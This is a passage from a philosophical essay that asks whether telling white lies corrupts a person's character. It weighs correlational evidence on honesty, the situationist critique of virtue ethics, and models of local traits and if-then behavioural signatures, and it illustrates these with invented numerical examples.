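(10 × 0.20) / (1 + 9 × 0.20) = 2.0 / 2.8 ≈ 0.71

So children whose conduct looks almost haphazard from one test to the next would rank in roughly the same order on one set of ten tests as on another. The formula works because the quirks of individual tests tend to cancel out, while whatever the tests have in common adds up.

But suppose we want to use the ten tests to predict what a child will do on one new test. The quirks of that one test don't cancel, and the correlation is now the square root of r times the reliability, which is only about 0.38. The two predictions come apart as follows when r = 0.20:

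| Number of past tests in the total | Correlation with the total of the same number of new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The middle column approaches 1, but the last column can never go above the square root of 0.20, which is about 0.45. Even if we watched a child on a thousand occasions, we could explain no more than a fifth of the variation in what children do on the next one. Aggregation therefore supports the belief that some people are more honest than others on average, but not the belief that we can count on an honest person to be honest in a particular unfamiliar situation.

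The corruption claim depends mostly on the belief about averages. If a man became somewhat more dishonest over his life as a whole, adding up his behaviour over many occasions would reveal the difference, but a single test would probably miss it.

Suppose that one general tendency accounts for all of the 0.20 correlation between tests, so that each test correlates with the tendency at 0.45. Suppose also that years of white lies shift a person's general tendency by one standard deviation, taking him from the middle of the population to being more dishonest than 84% of it. Even a change that large should move him up by only 0.45 of a standard deviation on any one kind of dishonesty, from the middle to about the 67th percentile. A more believable change in the general tendency would have a proportionately smaller effect. So the children's scores are compatible with step 2, but they suggest that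 any increase in dishonesty that spreads from one kind to another will be much smaller in the second.

This calculation assumes that the white lies have already changed the general tendency, and no correlation between tests can establish that. A high correlation would show that some children are consistently more honest than others, but it wouldn't show that telling lies makes a child less honest. A low correlation can't rule the change out either. If telling lies made every child slightly more willing to cheat on every test, the differences between children could stay the same, and so could the correlations between the tests.

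### Diaries, die rolls and school records

More recent studies find more consistency than the 1928 figure suggests. In one study described in the handbook chapter, Meindl and colleagues (2015) had college students report on their own honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. Students' reports at one point in the day correlated with their reports on the same trait later that day at between 0.35 and 0.74. When the researchers averaged each student's reports, the correlations between one half of the study and the other were higher, between 0.66 and 0.97, as we would expect from the formula.

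The individual figures are well above 0.20, but they aren't directly comparable with it, for two reasons. The students were describing themselves, and someone who thinks of himself as honest may well report honest behaviour every time he fills in the form. They also saw much the same friends and went to much the same classes from one day to the next. Doris argues that much of the regularity in people's behaviour comes from regularity in their circumstances. If that is true of these students, the diaries are more like repeating the answer-key test than like comparing the answer key with the party game.

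Bollich and colleagues (2016) avoided the first problem by having coders classify snippets of people's recorded speech. They found correlations above 0.47, both for individual behaviours and for averages. But they were studying empathy, gratitude, blame and condescension. Lies would be much harder to code this way, because a coder who hears a man praise a sweater can't tell whether he hates it.

Helzer and colleagues (2014) found that a person's acquaintances tended to agree about his moral character, including his honesty. The handbook chapter treats this as indirect evidence that character is consistent enough for others to see, and concludes from the research as a whole that radical scepticism about moral traits is not well supported. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it is less clear that the evidence counts against the moderate view, on which people differ in average honesty but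 any one of them may be honest with friends and dishonest with insurers. Acquaintances who all know someone from the same setting could agree about his honesty and still be wrong about whether he is honest on his tax returns.

The most important question is whether people's descriptions of themselves match what they do when they can gain by lying. Doris quotes psychologists who found little or no correlation between self-reports and observed behaviour for personality traits in general. Later research has found a stronger link for honesty. *Who Lies?* (Heck and colleagues, 2018) pooled 16 studies with a total of 5,002 participants. In such studies, a person typically rolls a die or tosses a coin in private and earns money for reporting certain results. The experimenter can't tell whether any particular person lied, but can tell that a group reported more winning results than chance would produce.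 The participants also completed personality questionnaires, some of which measured honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People who scored higher on this trait cheated less, and the effect was medium to large by the usual standards in psychology.

People answer a questionnaire by thinking back over many occasions, so their score roughly sums up many acts, while a die roll is only one. The result therefore fits the last column of the table above, where a long record predicts the next act better than one earlier act does but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

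Cheating of this kind also goes with some misconduct outside the laboratory. Cohn and Maréchal (2018) gave middle and high school students a cheating task and found that those who cheated were more likely to disrupt lessons, leave homework undone and miss school. A narrow habit of cheating for money in experiments would not explain a link between such different settings. But the link is with general rule-breaking, and skipping school isn't a form of deception. A student who doesn't care about rules may do all of these things without having any particular attitude to the truth.

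### Do people who tell more white lies also tell more serious ones?

*A Few Prolific Liars* (2015), by Kim Serota and Timothy Levine, separates little white lies from big lies, which the studies described so far do not. It used a survey in which nearly 3,000 people in Britain estimated how many of each they told. Roughly a tenth were prolific liars, who reported about six little lies and nearly three big ones a day. The rest averaged about one little lie a day and one big lie a week.

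The people who told the most white lies also told far more big lies. Some of this follows from how the groups were formed, since the heaviest liars will tend to tell more lies of every kind. But big lies also made up a larger share of the prolific liars' total, about one in three, compared with about one in eight for everyone else. If prolific liars were just unusually polite people, we would expect big lies to make up a smaller share of their lies than of other people's.

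This is probably the best survey evidence for the corruption claim, but an opponent who thinks white lies are a symptom of the liar's character, not a cause of it, would predict the same result. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show which lies came first. People who admit to six white lies a day may also be more willing than others to admit to big lies, which would make the two kinds of lie appear more closely related than they are.

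The pattern also depends heavily on the most prolific liars. Ruth, whom the moralist means to warn, tells only three white lies a year, far fewer than the average for everyone else. To test the warning, we would need to compare people who tell three white lies a year with similar people who tell none, not people who tell six lies a day with people who tell one.

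## The situationist argument against broad character traits

Seventy years after Hartshorne and May published their tests of schoolchildren, philosophers began using results like theirs against the idea of character. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, argued that people behave too inconsistently for most of them to have virtues such as compassion or honesty. Gilbert Harman reached a similar conclusion a year later in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology*. Both were attacking virtue ethics in the tradition of Aristotle, who thought good character was firm and hard to change. If they are right, the man with the sweater probably has no general honesty to damage by lying to his grandmother.

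### What broad traits would predict

Doris asks us to imagine two people using a phone booth in a shopping plaza. Jeff is a businessman who is always scheming to acquire more property, and Nina is a political activist who takes in stray cats. As each of them leaves the booth, a stranger drops a folder of papers in their path. Most of us would expect Nina to stop and help and Jeff to walk on. Doris thinks we could better predict who helps by knowing which of them had just found a coin in the phone.

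The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out the argument behind this example roughly as follows:

1. If most people had the traditional virtues or vices as global traits, psychologists running suitable experiments would find most people behaving as those traits predict.
2. Psychologists running suitable experiments do not find this.
3. So most people do not have the traditional virtues or vices as global traits.

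The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether both premises are true.

Premise 1 depends on what a global trait predicts. For Doris, it predicts both stability over time and consistency across different kinds of situation. His and Harman's argument is about consistency, and they don't dispute that most people are stable.

Doris also states the prediction as a probability. If a person has a virtue, then in any situation that calls for it, she should be markedly more likely to act on it than we would otherwise expect. Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, gives an example about lying. If a randomly chosen person has a 70% chance of not lying in some situation, an honest person's chance must be at least 70%, and most people would want it to be much higher. Doris thinks we can rarely make such predictions confidently from someone's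 supposed traits, especially when few people do the right thing.

People can behave differently in different situations without being inconsistent. A generous person, for example, doesn't have to give money to criminals or give away her last penny. As Alfano explains, a virtue makes a person responsive to a certain kind of reason, and for honesty the reason is that someone would otherwise be deceived. An honest person should nearly always respond to that reason, whatever her mood and however rushed she is. So the most telling experiments change something morally unimportant and test whether people's conduct changes too.

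The same test applies to vices. A callous person shouldn't become helpful because he has found a coin. If the argument works, it counts as much against dishonesty being a widespread global trait as against honesty being one.

### The dime and the shock generator

*Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) describes the phone booth experiment that the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin ran in 1972. The subjects were 41 adults using payphones in shopping malls in San Francisco and Philadelphia. An experimenter had left a dime in the coin return slot for some of them. A woman working with the researchers pretended to window-shop while she watched the caller's reflection. When the caller left, she walked slightly ahead and dropped her papers. She didn't know which callers had found a dime, so she couldn't drop the papers in a way that invited more help from one group.

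Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped her. Of the 25 who didn't, only one did.

No caller took part in both conditions, so we have to infer what each would have done in the other condition. If chance decided who found a dime, about 4% of the finders would have helped without it, but about 88% of them helped. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than 80 of every 100 people would help a stranger after finding ten cents but not otherwise. That is why Doris says Jeff will probably help if he finds the dime, and Nina very probably won't if she doesn't.

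There are good reasons to doubt the figures. The sample was tiny, and the encyclopedia reports replication problems, though it adds that many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failure to replicate a related experiment, in which callers found a letter that someone had apparently lost. When Weyant and Clark repeated that experiment in 1976, people who had found a dime were no more likely to mail the letter than people who hadn't. They didn't repeat the dropped-papers experiment, so their result doesn't directly refute it. It seems likely that good moods make people somewhat more helpful, but that the gap between 4% and 88% greatly exaggerates the effect.

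Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience provide stronger support. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping to study the effects of punishment on learning. Each volunteer was told to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the voltage each time from 15 volts to 450. The other man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. At 270 volts he was screaming and demanding to be let out, but an experimenter insisted that the volunteers continue. In the version philosophers usually discuss, 80% of the volunteers went to at least 270 volts, and 65% went all the way to 450.

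Hardly anyone expects this. When Milgram asked people how far they would go themselves, the average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody said they would go beyond 300. They thought at most 1 or 2% of other people would go to 450.

The volunteers don't seem to have been cruel, either. In another version, when the volunteer reached 150 volts, one experimenter told him to continue and the other told him to stop. The volunteers stopped there or one step later. Someone who enjoyed hurting people would presumably have kept going.

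One could object that people behave differently outside experiments. The encyclopedia describes a study in which Philpot and colleagues (2019) watched 219 security-camera recordings of aggressive incidents in the Netherlands, South Africa and Britain. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the recordings, a much higher rate than the laboratory results would suggest. But on average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people at a typical incident did nothing.

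All of this evidence concerns helping or harming, not lying. Harman and Doris concentrated on compassion because psychologists had run so many experiments on helping, and both expected research on other virtues to produce similar results. Situationists rely mainly on Hartshorne and May for evidence about honesty. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Croom quotes, takes their results to show that "a person who doesn't steal may nevertheless cheat".

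The dime experiment and the children's correlations are evidence of two different effects, either of which can occur without the other. In the dime experiment, average behaviour changed with the situation. The children's correlations show that people don't keep the same rank from one situation to another.

### How strong the conclusion is

Harman and Doris have both stated their conclusion more strongly than the evidence allows. Harman wrote in 1999 that there might be no such thing as character. Doris claims in *Lack of Character* (2002), as in his earlier paper, that "people typically lack character", though he says this is putting things crudely.

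The experiments can't show that nobody is compassionate. About a third of Milgram's volunteers refused to go to 450 volts, and one caller who found no dime still picked up the papers. Doris accepts that a few people may be truly virtuous and a few truly vicious, so a reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reads him as saying that robust traits are much rarer than people think. But Harman and Doris do think the experiments give us good reason to believe that most people don't have such traits, which is a stronger claim than that we lack evidence for them.

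Harman (2009) took a more cautious position in *Skepticism about Character Traits* than he had earlier. He argues that social psychology undermines our confidence that character traits obviously exist, but he does not think it demonstrates that there are none. He puts that confidence down to the fundamental attribution error. He compares people whose experience of others makes them sure that traits exist with psychotherapists whose experience with patients makes them sure that their therapy works.

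The comparison is a good one, but it only removes a reason to believe in traits and doesn't give us a reason to disbelieve in them. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, also doubts that people often make the errors seen in experiments when they judge one another in ordinary life. We usually form an opinion of a friend's honesty over years, rather than judging a stranger by a single act.

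### Four replies, and whether they help the moralist

Most philosophers who have written about the argument reject it. But some of the best defences of character against Harman and Doris make the corruption claim harder to believe.

The most common reply is that virtue has always been rare. Michael DePaul thinks the experimental results are roughly what Plato would have predicted, and Aristotle wrote that most people behave decently out of fear of punishment, not because they find wrongdoing shameful. If virtue ethics describes an ideal that few people reach, an experiment in which most people fall short does not count against it. Doris replies that this takes away much of the theory's appeal. Its supporters usually say that a good upbringing can make people virtuous, or nearly so, and they use virtue to explain ordinary behavior.

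Whoever is right about virtue ethics, this reply does little to support the corruption claim. On this view, most people lack the virtue of honesty, so they can't lose it by telling white lies. The moralist's warning would apply only to the few people who have the virtue, and they are probably the least likely to need it.

A second reply concerns who decides what counts as the same trait. In *Errors about errors*, Sreenivasan (2002) accepts the data but argues that the experimenters were not really testing for character traits, because they ignored how the subjects themselves understood the situation, counted behaviour only marginally connected with the trait, and disregarded virtue theory's concern with responding as one should.

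Suppose a boy in Hartshorne and May's tests peeps during a party game but never alters his marks. The researchers would record him as dishonest in one setting and honest in another. But if he thinks of peeping as part of the fun and of altering marks as fraud, he has never done anything he regards as cheating, and he might be consistent by his own standards. This can't explain all of the inconsistency that Hartshorne and May found, since a boy who alters his marks and then denies it presumably knows he is lying. Still, the correlation between settings might well have been higher if they had grouped the tests as the children saw them.

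If the man with the sweater has broad honesty of this kind, whether his lie affects it depends on how he sees the lie. If he thinks of praising a present as a way of saying thank you, and not as giving information, the lie may be as irrelevant to his honesty as peeping is to the boy's. Sreenivasan's reply therefore allows for both a global trait of honesty and white lies that don't affect it.

Situationists have a similar difficulty, because they need to say when two situations are different. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Doris never gives a satisfactory account of this. The complaint matters because the account affects how we describe changes in behavior. If a man who praises the ugly sweaters he gets as presents begins to praise bad novels, whether we call this escalation or transfer depends on whether we think receiving a present and judging a novel are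 the same kind of situation.

Other philosophers think that a competing motive outweighed compassion in the experiments. Milgram's volunteers may have cared about the man they believed they were shocking but cared more about obeying the experimenter or keeping their word to him. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argue that people in such experiments are often confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves, and that most of us don't realize how powerful this fear is. The obvious reply is that compassion isn't a robust trait if people stop acting on it whenever someone in authority politely insists. That seems right if we want to predict what people will do.

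Whether a motive is absent or only outweighed matters much more for the corruption claim. The man may have a real concern for the truth that is outweighed by kindness when his grandmother is watching his face. In that case, his concern could weaken, but the lie itself doesn't show that it has, any more than breaking a lunch appointment to take a neighbour to hospital shows that you care less about keeping appointments.

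Rachana Kamtekar argues that Harman and Doris have misunderstood the kind of consistency that virtue requires. As the encyclopedia explains her view, we should look for consistency with the person's own outlook, including her values, goals and plans. A nurse might tell grieving families that a patient died peacefully, whether or not it is true, but never falsify a chart. Someone counting her false statements would call her inconsistent, but she might say that she is looking after people in both cases.

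Harman answers that he is interested in whether the experiments cast doubt on ordinary beliefs about character or on some version of virtue ethics, and he thinks they do. We do ordinarily expect an honest person to do more than act consistently with her own outlook, since a con man could do that too.

Kamtekar's view suggests a better version of the corruption claim. Small lies may gradually change a person's outlook, so that she comes to care less about whether people know the truth. The nurse might start by comforting families and end by deciding for them what they can bear to know about a medical error. The experiments with dimes and electric shocks don't rule this out, because the researchers didn't measure anyone's outlook before and after.

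### Miller's mixed traits

In *Are Most of Us Honest People?*, Christian Miller reviews research on how and why people cheat. He argues from this evidence that most of us are neither honest nor dishonest, because we don't meet the requirements for either trait.

Mazar and her colleagues suggest that people cheat only as far as they can without thinking worse of themselves. If they are right, someone could fall short of both honesty and dishonesty. Suppose a man gets 4 questions right out of 20, marks his own paper in private, and receives a dollar for each correct answer he reports. An honest man would report 4. A man who cared only about money and knew nobody could catch him would report 20. Someone who behaves as they suggest might report 6. He has cheated, so he isn't honest, but he has turned down 14 dollars he could have taken.

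His motives are mixed too. If he stops at 6 only because he wants to keep thinking of himself as a decent person, he doesn't have the kind of motive Miller requires for the virtue of honesty. But we wouldn't expect a thoroughly dishonest man to care about seeing himself that way.

The mixed traits that Miller attributes to most people are global, because they affect behaviour in many different situations, but each contains both morally good and bad dispositions. A man with such a trait might be willing to cheat a little when he can excuse it, dislike feeling like a cheat, and be ready to lie to avoid embarrassment. His behaviour would vary a great deal because different situations would activate different parts of the trait.

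Miller's view is more favorable to the moralist than either rarity or situationism. If Miller is right, most people have a broad disposition that a lie could affect, even though it isn't honesty. The man who reports 6 correct answers this year could report 9 next year, getting worse without ever acquiring a vice. But the mixed trait doesn't guarantee that a white lie would have this effect. Praising the sweater might make him readier to lie to avoid embarrassment without changing his willingness to cheat for money.

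### What is left for a small lie to corrupt

If the situationists are right that most people lack global traits, then white lies are unlikely to give someone a global trait of dishonesty. Doris's view also counts against Jefferson's warning that lying eventually depraves all of the heart's good dispositions. Doris thinks that good and bad dispositions often coexist in the same person, so we shouldn't expect one bad habit to spoil the good ones.

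If situationism is right, the moralist's opponents also can't reassure us that white lies leave our general honesty intact, because most of us don't have any. Someone who says, "I can tell white lies because I'm basically an honest person," is relying on the same kind of broad trait as the moralist.

The situationist conclusion that people are neither generally honest nor generally dishonest is more secure in its first half than in its second. Alfano calls honesty a high-fidelity virtue, meaning that it requires nearly perfect consistency. A person who steals 30% of the time when she could isn't honest, even though she usually doesn't steal. A few lapses can therefore show that someone lacks general honesty, but it takes much more to show that someone isn't generally dishonest. Suppose a man deceives people for his own benefit one time in five when he has the chance, at work, at home and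 on his tax return. Our best guess on any given occasion is that he will be truthful, and we will be right 80% of the time. Yet few of us would call him honest, and many would call him dishonest in general.

This man may not have a global trait in Doris's sense, because he doesn't deceive people reliably in any setting. But the moralist's claim doesn't require such a trait. If white lies had raised his rate of deception from one in ten to one in five, they would have made him more dishonest in a sense that his family and employer would care about. The situationist argument rules out dishonesty as a fixed trait that shows itself nearly everywhere, but it is compatible with a higher average rate of deception.

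Doris's practical advice suggests another way for small lies to do damage. He imagines a married person whose colleague, after a long flirtation, offers a candlelit dinner while the spouse is away. Doris thinks it is more sensible to decline than to go and rely on one's good character. If he is right that circumstances have so much power over us, we ought to be careful about the circumstances we create, including by lying. A man who tells his new employer that he speaks some Italian, because it seems a harmless way to sound interesting, may later find himself in front of a client with a contract to translate. He could then cheat the client, who would be harmed just as much even if the first lie had not made the man a worse person.

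### A correlation that doesn't move

Correlations, like the children's scores, compare different people, but the corruption claim is about change within one person. This is the most serious problem with using either as evidence against the claim.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Five colleagues sometimes get presents they dislike, and they regularly file expense claims. In the first year, we record how often each of them falsely praises a disappointing present and how often each pads a claim. In the second year, each of them falsely praises 25 more in every hundred disappointing presents. Suppose this makes each of them pad 10 more claims in every hundred, and nothing else changes.

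| | Presents falsely praised, year 1 | Presents falsely praised, year 2 | Claims padded, year 1 | Claims padded, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Ben | 15% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Cal | 20% | 45% | 10% | 20% |
| Dee | 25% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Eve | 30% | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 20% | 45% | 30% | 40% |

To find the correlation for the first year, we take each person's distance from the average in both settings. For presents, the distances are −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. For claims, they are 0, 10, −20, −10 and 20. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the results gives 100. The squares of the distances add up to 250 for presents and 1,000 for claims, so

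correlation = 100 / √(250 × 1,000) = 100 / 500 = 0.2

The correlation of 0.2 is close to the one Hartshorne and May found. In the second year, everyone's figures rise by the same amounts as the averages. Each person is exactly as far from the average as before, so the correlation is still 0.2. Yet the five people are now padding a third more of their claims, entirely because of white lies.

The correlation is low because the colleagues differ so much in how often they pad claims for reasons unrelated to presents. Cal may have a strict manager, and Eve may be in debt. White lies have the same effect on each of them, but these other differences are much larger than the differences in how often they praise presents.

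Suppose instead that white lies have no effect on expense claims, and that the two are linked in the first year only because people who care less about the truth do a little more of both. When the colleagues take up white lies in the second year, their expense claims stay the same, and the correlation is still 0.2. A researcher who looked only at correlations couldn't tell this office from the one in the table, although the corruption claim is true in one and false in the other.

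Correlations do put some limit on the size of the effect. In the table, 25 extra white lies per hundred presents lead to 10 extra padded claims per hundred, or 0.4 of a claim per lie. If each white lie the colleagues were already telling in the first year had done as much damage, Eve would have been padding 8 more claims per hundred than Ann for that reason alone. Such differences are just large enough to produce the first-year correlation of 0.2. If the correlation had been zero, a moralist who thought that every white lie does the same damage would have to explain what was hiding the damage.

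The average rate of padded expense claims rises from 30% to 40% in the first office and stays at 30% in the second. But in a real company, the average could have moved because the expense rules changed between the two years. To test the corruption claim, a researcher would have to get a randomly chosen group of staff to tell more white lies, leave the rest alone, and compare how often the two groups padded their expenses.

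## Local traits and if-then patterns of lying

Situationists doubt that most of us have broad traits such as honesty, so they need another way to explain why our friends and colleagues are as predictable as they are. Doris proposes that each of us has many narrow traits. This matters for the corruption claim because a white lie could strengthen a narrow trait without making the liar any worse in the rest of his life.

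### Honest at work

A local trait, in Doris's sense, is a lasting disposition that appears in only one kind of situation, which can be very narrow. He allows that a person might reliably help a stranger pick up papers just after finding a dime in a pay phone, but reliably walk past after checking for change and finding none. Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, illustrates the view with "office-party-temperance", which a man could have while drinking far too much at family gatherings. Similarly, Doris can accept that someone is reliably honest at work but not elsewhere.

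Doris calls a personality of this kind fragmented, because local dispositions to honesty and to dishonesty will often turn up in the same person. We could still predict much of what someone would do from a fairly complete list of her local traits. We would also rarely notice the inconsistency, because most people's circumstances are so regular. Colleagues who see a man only at the office may never find out that he is dishonest elsewhere.

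Swanson, in *John Doris' Excellence Adventure*, objects that local traits don't explain much. If we ask why a man owned up to a mistake at the office and someone answers, "Because he's honest at work," we learn little beyond the fact that he tends to tell the truth there. Doris himself warns, in a passage Swanson quotes, that talk of dispositions is empty if it means only that a person acted in some way because he was disposed to. Doris accepts that motives and emotions lie behind the behaviour, but Swanson complains that he takes little interest in them.

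We can use a regularity without being able to explain it, just as a driver can plan around a car that won't start on cold mornings without knowing why. But the corruption claim is about what happens when something changes, so we need to know what causes the behaviour. A man who is honest at work only because his employer checks everything will probably behave differently when the checks stop. If he is honest because he respects his colleagues, he will probably also be honest with them in the pub.

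### From the situation to the lie

Walter Mischel is often regarded as the leader of the situationist movement in psychology, largely because of his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later complained that readers had misunderstood the book and that he had never meant to say that situations are the main cause of what people do. He and Yuichi Shoda went on to develop the cognitive-affective personality system, a model of how a person and a situation together produce behaviour.

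In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) list five kinds of mental unit that make up the system: ways of classifying people and situations, beliefs and expectations, feelings, goals and values, and skills and plans for acting. These units can activate or inhibit one another. People differ in which units come to mind easily and in how those units are linked, and Mischel and Shoda assume that these differences are stable.

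They don't discuss lying, but their model would describe the lie about the sweater roughly like this:

1. The man notices certain features of the situation, such as that his grandmother made the sweater herself and is watching his face.
2. He takes it as a moment when the truth would hurt someone, not as a request for his opinion of the sweater.
3. This activates a dread of disappointing her, a belief that she will never find out, and a wish to keep her happy. Together they may inhibit the thought that he is about to lie.
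4. They also activate something he knows how to do, which is to make a warm remark, and he makes it.

In the model, many of these steps happen at once, and later ones can reinforce earlier ones. Mischel and Shoda's example is a patient waiting for test results. She looks for signs of danger, the signs make her anxious, and the anxiety makes her look harder. What a person does also affects the situations he meets next. If his lie delights the grandmother, she may knit a matching scarf, and he may be tempted to lie again.

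A stable personality system can produce very different behaviour as the situation changes. Mischel and Shoda describe a woman who gets irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, and a man who likes being left alone and gets irritated when people tell him personal stories. Only she will be irritable in a quiet office, and only he will be in a chatty one. They may be equally irritable on average, but each has a distinctive if-then pattern, which psychologists call a behavioural signature.

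To check whether such a system could produce patterns like these, Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people on a computer. They differed only in how their mental units were linked and in how strongly features of a situation activated those units. When exposed to 15 situations, most of the simulated people showed a stable pattern. The 100 stability correlations averaged 0.66, and 90 of them were above 0.20.

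The imaginary people also differed in how much of the behaviour they showed overall, although the program contained no unit for a general disposition. So one person could be more dishonest than another on average without having a general trait of dishonesty, because more of his particular links lead to lies. This is another possible explanation for the modest general tendency Burton found in the schoolchildren's scores. But the simulation shows only that this is possible, and Mischel and Shoda point out that the size of the correlations depends on how much randomness they built in.

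The encyclopedia quotes the psychologist John Johnson, who wrote in 1999 that the model merely gives new names to the desires, beliefs and abilities people already use in common-sense explanations of behavior. This seems fair, since someone with no training in psychology could have written the four steps above. But the model still adds something to a bare local trait, which leaves out this kind of explanation. Its more serious limitation is that it doesn't identify the beliefs and feelings behind any particular person's lies.

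### The summer camp

The best-known evidence for if-then patterns comes from a summer camp. An earlier camp study had found little evidence for broad traits. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts that Theodore Newcomb studied how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations and was shocked to find an average correlation between situations of only about 0.14, which he reported in 1929.

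More than half a century later, Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright returned to the problem with video cameras and computers. They studied children aged 7 to 13 at a residential camp that treated behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Observers recorded each child's behaviour for an average of 167 hours over six weeks, and the researchers published their analysis of the patterns in 1994.

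Hartshorne and May had classified situations by place and activity, such as classroom tests and party games. Shoda and his colleagues wanted distinctions that mattered to the children. They asked children and staff to say everything they could about particular campers, and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The most prominent features were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers then studied five situations. In the three unpleasant ones, another child teased or threatened the camper, an adult warned the camper, or an adult imposed a time out. In the two pleasant ones, another child approached the camper in a friendly way or an adult praised the camper.

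Nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers compared each child with the other children in the same situation. This gave every child a profile, which showed where he or she was more or less aggressive than the rest. They drew each profile twice, using different occasions, and measured how well the two versions agreed. If a child had only a general level of aggression plus random variation, the shape of the profile should also be random, and the average correlation should be zero. Mischel and Shoda report these averages:

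| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |

Chance could easily account for the figures for whining and friendly talk in the last column, but not for the others. The researchers couldn't calculate a figure for physical aggression across all five situations because hardly any child hit anyone after being praised.

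When an adult gave a warning, one child was more verbally aggressive than the others by more than two standard deviations, but the same child was less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. A second child was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way and not especially aggressive when warned. Averaging over situations would hide these patterns, which were the most useful thing the staff knew about the two children.

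An average of 0.47 is moderate. It shows that the patterns are real, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. Six weeks is a short time, and children whose behaviour problems brought them to the camp may have had more marked patterns than most people do. The researchers also didn't measure lying, so their results don't show that people have if-then patterns of lying, though it is reasonable to expect that they do.

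In a study of conscientiousness in 63 college students, those who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent than others from one kind of situation to another. But their if-then patterns were much more stable, with an average correlation of about 0.5, compared with close to zero for the other students. If honesty works the same way, a man who says he is "basically honest" may be right that his character is stable, even though part of that stability is always lying about the same things.

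### A liar's profile

Suppose Tom often lies to spare people's feelings, never lies about money, and sometimes lies to avoid blame. His colleague Leo has a different pattern. The invented figures below show how often each of them lies, depending on how he sees the situation.

| How he sees the situation | Tom lies | Leo lies |
|---|---|---|
| The truth would hurt someone's feelings | 80% | 10% |
| A lie would make him money | 0% | 70% |
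| The truth would get him blamed | 40% | 40% |
| Average, if all three are equally common | 40% | 40% |

If we knew only their averages, we would expect Tom and Leo to be equally likely to lie on an insurance form. Knowing their profiles, we would trust Tom's form and check Leo's carefully. We would ask Leo if we wanted a frank opinion of a poem.

People seem to use patterns like these when they judge one another. *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception* (Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, 2005) found that observers use them to infer a person's motives and traits. Friends who knew these patterns would probably call Tom kind and a little cowardly, and Leo greedy.

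The profile also affects what we should conclude when someone starts to lie more. Suppose Tom meets each of three kinds of situation ten times a month. He tells 8 lies to spare feelings and 4 to avoid blame, which makes 12 lies on 30 occasions. Then he becomes a manager and has to comment on his staff's work, so he now has 25 chances a month to hurt someone's feelings. He still meets the other situations ten times each, and his rate of lying in each kind of situation stays the same. He now tells 20 lies to spare feelings and 4 to avoid blame, or 24 lies on 45 occasions. The number of lies has doubled and his overall rate has risen from 40% to 53%, but his dispositions haven't changed. To show that his white lies were corrupting him, we would need to find a change in one of the other rows, such as a few lies about money.

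Tom's profile could reflect three local traits or a single broad one. Webber argues that a trait is a tendency to feel inclined, with a certain strength, to behave in a certain way. Someone can have the inclination in every relevant situation and still not act on it when another inclination is stronger. Suppose Tom's concern for the truth has a strength of 5 in every situation. His wish to spare people's feelings is usually about 7, his wish for money is 2, and his fear of blame varies between 3 and 7, depending on what he has done. If he lies whenever the competing inclination is stronger than his concern for the truth, he will usually lie to spare feelings, sometimes lie to avoid blame, and never lie for money.

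This affects where we should look for corruption. If years of white lies reduced Tom's concern for the truth from 5 to 4, he would lie more often to avoid blame. He still wouldn't lie about money, because 4 is more than 2. A researcher who tested only his honesty about money would wrongly conclude that the white lies had done no harm. On the local-trait view, by contrast, the white lies shouldn't make him lie more about either money or blame.

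Webber's approach lets us choose strengths after the fact to fit almost anything Tom does. To test it, we would have to estimate the strengths from some situations and use them to predict what he does in others.

### Traits as distributions

The psychologist William Fleeson has tried to reconcile broad traits with variable behaviour. In studies like his, people carry a device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, for instance how outgoing they are being on a scale from 1 to 7. Fleeson identifies the trait with the whole distribution of a person's scores. An introvert is very outgoing at times, but less often than an extravert.

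A person's average feelings and conduct are steadier than what they feel or do at any one moment. The psychologist Larsen found this in reports that 42 people made on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions.

To explain the distribution, Fleeson's whole trait theory holds that a person's beliefs, goals and ways of interpreting situations produce the states that make it up, much as they produce behaviour in Mischel and Shoda's model. A person can therefore have both a broad trait and a distinctive if-then pattern.

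In these terms, the moralist can say that white lies shift the distribution of a man's behaviour a little towards dishonesty. That would be worth knowing, but we still wouldn't know whom he was likely to deceive. Tom and Leo both lie on 40% of occasions, so if we count only lies and truths, their distributions are the same. To know whether a shift means more white lies about poems or more false insurance claims, we need the part of the theory that explains the states.

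### Who decides that a lie is harmless?

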